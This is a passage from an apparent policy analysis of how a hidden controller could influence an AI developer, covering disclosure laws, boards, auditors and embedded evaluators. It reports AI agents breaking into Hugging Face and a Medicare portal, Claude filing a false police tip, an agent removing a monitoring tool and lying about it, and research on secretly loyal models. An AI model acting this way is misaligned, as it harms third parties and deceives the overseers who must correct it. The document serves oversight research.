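For years, Companies House, which runs the register, accepted most filings without checking them. In November 2025 it began requiring directors and people with significant control to prove their identity. This makes it harder to invent an owner, but Keel's brother could easily pass the check by proving his real identity.

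Public registers also reduce company owners' privacy. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened member states' registers to the general public, finding that it interfered too much with owners' private lives.

### New York's list of owners

New York's 5% threshold would cover all three funds. A privately held developer has to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or who did in the previous five years. The list of past owners could be especially useful. If Keel's brother sold his stake to one of the funds in 2025, an investigator would have a reason to ask where the fund got the money.

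For a listed developer, the disclosure threshold rises to 50%. Federal filings would still show holders above 5%, which reduces the effect of the higher threshold. But the threshold applies to an "interest" in the company, and a shareholder's voting power can differ from its economic stake. Under Anthropic's planned share structure, for example, the founders' holding company would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share.

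The developer files the statement but may not know who its owners are. Vera could list the three funds in good faith, because she has never heard of Keel. The penalty for failing to file, or failing to correct false information, is $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that California counts as a large developer. The state must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but the section doesn't clearly require it to name their owners.

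### What developers must disclose about their conduct

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those whose corporate group has more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model.

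New York's law requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to comply with its AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that under the code and California's law, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity, while in New York it is always 72 hours.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
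| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety practices | Publish a framework and follow it | The same | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Use of models inside the company | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Incident reports state whether internal use was involved | Risk assessment begins before release |
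| Who owns the developer | Not required | Required | Not required |

None of the three requires a developer to say who controls it in the broader sense that includes lenders, suppliers and governments. California's law mentions control only to determine which companies' revenue to add together. The EU code comes a little closer by requiring developers to say which people and committees are responsible for managing serious risks, though Fernhill would answer with its official organisation chart.

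The threshold of 10^26 operations may also become outdated. A company that trains equally good models with less computing power could fall outside the law, so California's technology department has to review the definitions every year.

### What the first year showed

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable, seeing the law as a first step that generates evidence. In their account, it trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' statements. The field is small enough that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

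In May, OpenAI published a framework saying it would place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI then released several models without assigning any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and it did assess the models under a different framework. The watchdog needed no inside information because it could compare one public document with another. But OpenAI chose what to promise, and a developer that promised less would have been harder to catch.

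The rules on incidents have worked less well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law recognises four kinds of critical incident. Two involve death or injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can be serious without fitting any of these. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

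Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. That delay of at least two months is longer than California's 15-day reporting deadline, but the deadline probably would not have applied, because the prime minister described the direct effects as minor. Any report would also have gone to an office in California.

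In the other case, Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Better monitoring might have helped, but a shorter deadline would not have helped much before Anthropic noticed the tip, because California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident.

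Both incidents left traces on someone else's computers, and neither company intended them. Someone hiding their control of a developer would try not to leave traces, so outsiders would probably take longer than two months to hear about it.

California may tighten its AI rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and require ongoing outside oversight. None of these recommendations would require developers to name their owners.

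### Which hidden controllers these rules would expose

Disclosure rules are strongest against hidden ownership, because Keel has to lie or break the law to stay off the lists. The lie won't reveal him by itself, but a prosecutor could charge him for it. He must also choose between a few large holdings, which appear in filings, and many small ones. Eleven nominees with 4.9% each would hold 53.9% of Fernhill without any of them reaching 5%, but Keel would have to pay all eleven and keep them quiet.

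If Orrin controlled Fernhill through its computing contract, the AI laws would reveal almost nothing. Stock market rules would reveal more if Fernhill were listed. It would have to file any contract on which its business substantially depended, though it could black out some terms, and disclose if a single customer supplied a tenth or more of its revenue. Investors would then know that Orrin could halt Fernhill, but they wouldn't see Fernhill's managers asking Orrin for permission.

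No filing would expose an executive whom Keel had bribed or blackmailed, since she would be the one signing it.

SB 53 deliberately leaves a gap that lets secret government orders go undisclosed. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and developers may redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. An unexplained redaction in Fernhill's framework might therefore be a clue to a secret order, as Apple's withdrawal of encryption was in Britain, but companies also redact trade secrets, so most redactions will have more ordinary explanations.

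SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff. But an unauthorised change counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. Fernhill could discover that someone had secretly trained its model to favour Keel's companies when advising banks, and have no duty under the law to report it.

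An AI system that was gaining control of Fernhill might appear in the confidential summaries about internal use, because developers have to assess the risk that a model will get around their oversight. These summaries should cover events like the one at OpenAI, where an agent removed a monitoring tool and falsely denied it. That incident might also have been a critical incident, depending on whether it materially raised catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first. But if Fernhill's managers had simply stopped disagreeing with the model, they would probably see no risk to report.

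## Whether a board could notice or resist hidden control

Directors can see things that no public filing contains. They can read Fernhill's unredacted contract with Orrin, question Vera in private and dismiss her if they don't believe her answers. But the boards of Crypto AG and First American did not expose those companies' hidden owners.

### What a board needs

A board can restrain a hidden controller only if it has information that management hasn't filtered, the power to dismiss the chief executive, and independence from the controller.

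Suppose an engineer at Fernhill finds training data that nobody can account for. Her report reaches the board only if her manager, the head of research and Vera each pass it on. If each passes on 80% of such reports, the board receives roughly half. If Keel has recruited Vera, the board receives none, and the directors have no way to notice that reports are missing. They can reduce this risk by letting staff contact them directly and by hiring their own experts. They should also ask who writes the summaries they read before meetings. If Fernhill's model writes them, it influences what the directors know about every subject the summaries cover, including the model itself.

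The board has to be able to dismiss Vera in practice as well as in law. Directors with the votes to replace her may not dare to do so if the staff would leave with her or a lender would demand its money back.

A board's independence depends on who chose its directors and who can remove them. Keel can elect Fernhill's whole board with his 60 votes, so even well-informed directors who could safely dismiss Vera would keep their seats only as long as he liked their decisions.

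### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has split the power to choose its board between its founders and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
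| A | The public, and the founders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

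*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

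This structure makes secret share purchases nearly useless. If Keel bought every share the public owns, he still couldn't elect any directors as long as most of the founders agreed with each other. If they didn't, their share would vote in the same proportions as the public's, and Keel would win, but only three of the seven seats.

A hidden controller would have to influence people instead. The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, so any three of them could fill the trust with people they prefer. A majority of the founders is currently four, but if only three founders remained, two would presumably be enough. But journalists and rivals watch these people closely, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the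 company. An unexplained payment to one of them would look much stranger than a payment to a fund manager.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that for one of the trust's four board seats, the nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and let employees vote on it. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust needs all four of its directors to outvote the other three, so this seat can decide whether it has a majority.

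The check would make it harder for captured trustees to take over the board. It would also hinder honest trustees from acting against captured founders, because Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

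The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, but one of them resigned in May. The seat was still empty in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), reports that the trust's directors made up half of the board for those five months, and that under the charter at the time the chief executive could break most ties.

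It is harder to judge how much unfiltered information Anthropic's directors get. According to loops, before the listing the company had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run large organisations and would probably recognise a suspicious contract, but to find out whether someone had tampered with a model, they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or on the outside evaluators who now work inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust, too, looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

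For three years, outsiders couldn't check how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders would serve as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. But Anthropic did not publish the details, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

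The agreements governing the trust and the founders' company became public in October 2026, as exhibits to the share filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found other terms in the exhibits that outsiders had not seen, including two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. The proxies matter little now that the founders have 50.1% of the vote, but they show that a private company can keep such arrangements undisclosed.

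### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, so investors could not vote to overrule the directors. Altman still returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

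The directors complained largely about what Altman hadn't told them. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss him, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which most people assumed belonged to the company. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them. The former directors have an obvious interest in defending their decision. But if Toner is right about the fund, the directors of a leading AI developer didn't know who legally owned its startup fund.

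OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but reinstated him because nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The directors had legal control, but without those employees the company couldn't have trained anything. Outsiders had believed that the board was in charge, but Altman, the staff and Microsoft could together reverse its most important decision. Nobody had concealed this power, but outsiders could not have learned of it from OpenAI's charter.

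In a paper that Gioino describes, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see a pattern in such failures and compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and large losses in its market value, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors, like those at Ben & Jerry's, achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

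Fried and Reiter could find only three companies with directors or trustees of this kind, and the third is Anthropic, whose trust hasn't yet faced such a conflict. Fried's account also assumes that OpenAI's directors acted to protect safety, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

The OpenAI episode may make boards look weaker against a hidden controller than they would be. OpenAI's directors gave the public one vague sentence of explanation, so employees had little reason to side with them against a leader they liked. If Fernhill's directors could show staff the bank records of Keel's payments to Vera, far fewer people would threaten to leave with her. But the directors would need those records before dismissing her, since she could destroy evidence once she knew they were looking.

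### OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public mission against investors' interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

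OpenAI's nonprofit therefore has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors. OpenAI also made its commitments to a public official, whom nobody at the company appoints. Fried thinks OpenAI may ask to change them if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, but it would have to ask someone outside the company.

The Foundation is weaker on independence. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, so removing that board would mostly mean removing themselves. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board. The two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. They could notice and object to something the others had accepted, but they couldn't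 dismiss anyone on their own.

The committee also needs good information to use its veto well. An internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee can overrule that decision. But a model with a secret loyalty to Keel might pass every test for dangerous abilities, and the committee would then see no reason to use its veto.

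Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thinks these protections are stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She also says it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

### The case for founder control, and the case against

Founders who control a company can refuse investors who want it to take more risks for more profit. A public benefit corporation's directors have some protection from lawsuits if they put the mission first, but shareholders with enough votes could still replace them. Investors can't do this at Anthropic. Amazon and Google owned about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, but their Class N shares don't let them vote on its directors. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, and its suppliers have contractual rights, including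 conditions on when it can draw the financing they have promised. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The public versions of the contracts omit details such as the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

Founder control also hasn't obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies listing with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders can probably insist on extra votes most easily when investors are eager to buy, so the extra votes may result from a company's strength rather than cause it. Share prices don't measure whether a company kept to its mission.

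The argument against founder control is that nobody can remove the founders. According to Anthropic's filing, buyers of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, and each founder can keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. This protects the mission from everyone else if the founders stay honest and competent, but it would equally protect someone who bribed or blackmailed enough of them.

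The main answer to this objection is the trust, whose four directors could still dismiss a founder as chief executive if they all agreed. But that founder would keep a share in the 50.1% vote, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the staff would matter more than the vote. In June, before Anthropic published the terms of its listing, Fried argued that the trust would behave sensibly because a supermajority of investors could abolish it. If Mowshowitz is right about the new terms, the founders and employees the trust is supposed to check are now the people best placed to overrule it.

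KSL reports that once the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. If the groups come up for election in different years, nobody could replace a majority of the seven directors in a single election. This would slow down anyone trying to remove captured directors as much as it would slow down a hostile buyer.

### Why a captured board reports nothing unusual

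If Keel chooses Fernhill's directors, they will tell shareholders that they have reviewed the company's management and found no problems. An honest board that found no problems would say the same, and so would an honest board that believed there were none because Vera had withheld information from it.

A long run of board reports that disclose no problems with management can be a bad sign. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has captured Fernhill's board, that an honest board would disclose a problem in one year out of ten, and that a captured board never would. After one year without a disclosure, the chance that the board is captured rises to about 11%. After ten such years it is about 24%, because an honest board would have had only a 35% chance of disclosing nothing for that long. These numbers are invented, and a well-run company may have little to disclose.

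Keel could stay hidden by controlling only one of the seven directors, the one who decides which complaints the board investigates. The other six could be honest and still never hear about him.

Keel's position is much weaker if someone else chooses some of the directors. Delaware law lets any director inspect a company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, so one determined director can examine payments and contracts without the others' support. If Fernhill's employees chose one of the seven directors, Keel would still win every vote, but he would have to hide his control from a director he hadn't picked, who could read the accounts and resign publicly.

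Anthropic's structure has an advantage over OpenAI's because two groups choose its directors. Someone who captured the trust would still face three directors elected by the founders' vote, and someone who captured the founders would still face four chosen by the trust. At OpenAI, a single body appoints every director, and most of that body's members would be reporting on themselves.

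## What outside auditors can and cannot find

If Keel chooses Fernhill's directors, somebody who doesn't depend on them has to check what they say. Outside auditors examine a company that does not employ or direct them. Nobody has measured how often their audits uncover a hidden controller, but economists have estimated how often anyone catches fraud at large listed companies, which must all pay an outside firm to check their accounts every year.

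### How much fraud goes undetected

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the number of undetected frauds by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. Late that year a scandal broke over the accounts of its client Enron, an energy company, and Andersen soon went out of business. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked too.

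Suppose 2 in every 100 ordinary companies get caught committing fraud, compared with 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients exposed every fraud among them, then 6 in every 100 ordinary companies were also committing fraud. Only 2 of those 6 got caught, so ordinary scrutiny finds a third of frauds.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies in this way. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and used four definitions:

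| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share detected in normal times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Misstated accounts that the company later corrected, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of every kind | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the companies settled before any court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive.

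The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients, which included Enron, were as a group no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud or fraud risk for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of them. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, Andersen's former clients and other companies had similar rates of detected fraud.

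It also assumes that the extra scrutiny found everything, which is almost certainly false. About a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. Any missed frauds would make the normal detection rate lower, so one third is closer to an upper limit than to a midpoint. If the scrutiny found only 80% of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%.

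Hidden control is probably harder to find than accounting fraud. An invented bank balance won't match the bank's records, so an auditor can catch it by asking the bank. Keel's instructions to his three fund managers don't have to appear in Fernhill's books, so Fernhill's accounts could be completely accurate while he decides who runs the company.

### Ten years of approved accounts at Wirecard

Even an invented bank balance can go undetected for years if the auditor doesn't ask the bank to confirm it. The audit firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty largest listed companies. It said that much of its profit came from partners in Asia who handled payments on its behalf, and that the proceeds were in accounts run by trustees.

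In early 2019 the Financial Times reported suspicious accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The newspaper published internal Wirecard documents that October, and the company hired a second audit firm, KPMG, to conduct a special review.

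KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partners' business had existed from 2016 to 2018 and lacked adequate evidence for about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. The report did not prove fraud. Days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that the review had found nothing incriminating. EY, which was auditing the 2019 accounts, refused to sign them after two banks in the Philippines said in June that documents showing €1.9 billion in their accounts were false. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

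The Financial Times reported that for about three years EY relied on papers from a trustee rather than asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the cash. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors as well as investors. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

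KPMG only needed the freedom to tell the public that it couldn't confirm the company's claims, even if it didn't know where the money was. An evaluator at an AI developer needs the same freedom.

Wirecard may also have had a Russian agent among its top executives, which no audit of its accounts would have revealed. Its chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, fled as the company collapsed. Der Spiegel and other outlets reported in 2024 that Russian military intelligence had recruited him about ten years earlier, and British prosecutors later told a court that he had directed a spy ring for Russia. If the reports are right, he was a Russian agent for about six years while helping to run a leading German company. EY, which had not been asked to look for foreign agents, approved Wirecard's accounts for most of that time.

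### METR at Anthropic

For years, outside testers mostly saw an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in because they arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. An evaluator has to work inside the company to assess these risks.

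In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto what they publish.

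METR has already used this kind of freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, it said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026), and Anthropic planned to change the report.

A second disagreement shows what an outsider can learn by reading a company's private documents. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and thought a figure above two was plausible. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),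 METR agrees with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but anyone who read nothing else would have got the wrong impression. Only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

Redaction is the main weakness of the arrangement. For its November assessment of how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

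Redactions aren't always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond the omissions noted in the text.

When most of the evidence is secret, the public has to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays the evaluator and what else it needs from the developer. Anthropic thinks evaluators should own no shares in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. This is a small benefit compared with the fees EY earned from Wirecard. But METR can't study a company's internal models without the company's consent, and an evaluator that expects to ask again next year has a reason to avoid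 offending the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in November. The first three study the behaviour of AI models and test for dangerous tendencies, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
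| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI has to confirm anything staff say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | The first phase covers only that run |
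| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The details of these assignments come largely from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

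In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to what Altman promised. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI had to approve, will spend six weeks at OpenAI, unpaid. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

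In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' messages on Slack. She also thinks that only two of the four can really talk to employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

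Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, under terms that give Apollo some protection. They can publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told the assessors, Apollo can report the refusal.

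OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is one of seven principles that the company published in September, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers, but it would be a bad rule for evidence of hidden control. If an assessor told Fernhill's management that it had found signs of Keel's influence, Vera could spend the waiting period deleting messages.

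### Who has to ask who controls the company

None of the assignments OpenAI has described includes finding out who controls the company, and METR's published work on Anthropic doesn't cover this question for Anthropic either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as intended. It also calls for continuous access and detailed reports at least every quarter. These priorities are reasonable, since AI evaluators know how to test models and have no particular skill in tracing shareholders.

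An evaluator might still come across a hidden controller by accident. While checking Fernhill's training data, Apollo's staff might notice thousands of examples that favour Keel's companies. But Apollo tests whether a model works against its developer's intentions. If Vera ordered the training on Keel's behalf, the model would be doing what Fernhill's chief executive intended. To recognise the problem, the evaluator would have to compare the model's behaviour with Fernhill's published rules rather than with what management says it wants.

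Suppose instead that an engineer tells an evaluator that Vera takes instructions from Keel. Under terms like Apollo's, the evaluator could publish this only if Fernhill confirmed it or other evidence established it. Vera would presumably refuse to confirm it. The evaluator could then report that Fernhill had declined to confirm something, which might alarm a careful reader but wouldn't name Keel.

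Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. If Fernhill had a similar committee and Keel had chosen its members, he would learn the evaluators' findings before the public did.

Financial auditors come closest to being responsible for asking who controls a company. International accounting rules require a company to name its "ultimate controlling party", and American rules require it to disclose certain control relationships. Auditing standards require auditors to look for related parties, meaning people and companies that could control or strongly influence the client. At Fernhill, the auditors would ask Vera for a list, read the board's minutes and large contracts, and look for payments that made no business sense.

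This could work well against a lender or supplier. If Fernhill's lender agreed to overlook a broken promise just before its own candidate became head of research, both events would leave documents that an auditor can read. It would work badly against Keel, because Vera has never heard of him and so can't list him, and he pays the fund managers from his own accounts. BCCI's auditors, who had the hidden owner's books, wrote the report that helped to prove who owned First American. First American's books recorded only the official shareholders.

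### Finding concealed objectives in a model

When the hidden influence is in the model itself, auditors can look for it by examining the model directly. Researchers test how well this works by training a model to have a secret goal and then asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores by exploiting supposed quirks in the scoring program used in training, such as a bias toward recipes containing chocolate. The model did not reveal this objective when asked. Of the four teams that investigated it, the three that could examine its inner workings and training data identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

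This result is encouraging for evaluators with deep access, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The successful teams also had two advantages, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The training data may have mattered most, because it included documents describing the quirks.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents are cheap to run, so a developer could investigate every version of every model this way, but at those rates, finding nothing would not be reassuring.

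*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, tested auditing methods on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that helped it ask the model varied questions. Tools for examining the model's inner workings helped in some cases, but often less than separate tests of those tools had suggested. This complicates the earlier experiment's lesson, because better access to a model helps only if the investigator can use it.

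All of these researchers planted the objective themselves, so they knew it existed and what counted as a correct answer. An auditor at Fernhill would know neither. Suppose one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and an audit detects three-quarters of those models but also raises a false alarm on 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag seven or eight and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly 13% of its alarms would be real. A model that passed would still have about a 0.3% chance of having a secret loyalty, down from 1%. Nobody knows the real rates for released models.

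An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate further, but it would not be proof. A model can favour a company by accident if its training text often praises the company, so the next step would be to check the logs and training data to find out whether someone introduced the behaviour deliberately, and who.

However, a confirmed loyalty would reveal more than most other evidence. A loyalty is useful to Keel only if it benefits him, so an auditor who works out what the model favours has a good lead on his identity, which they could never get from the share register.

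### Voluntary access and compulsory powers

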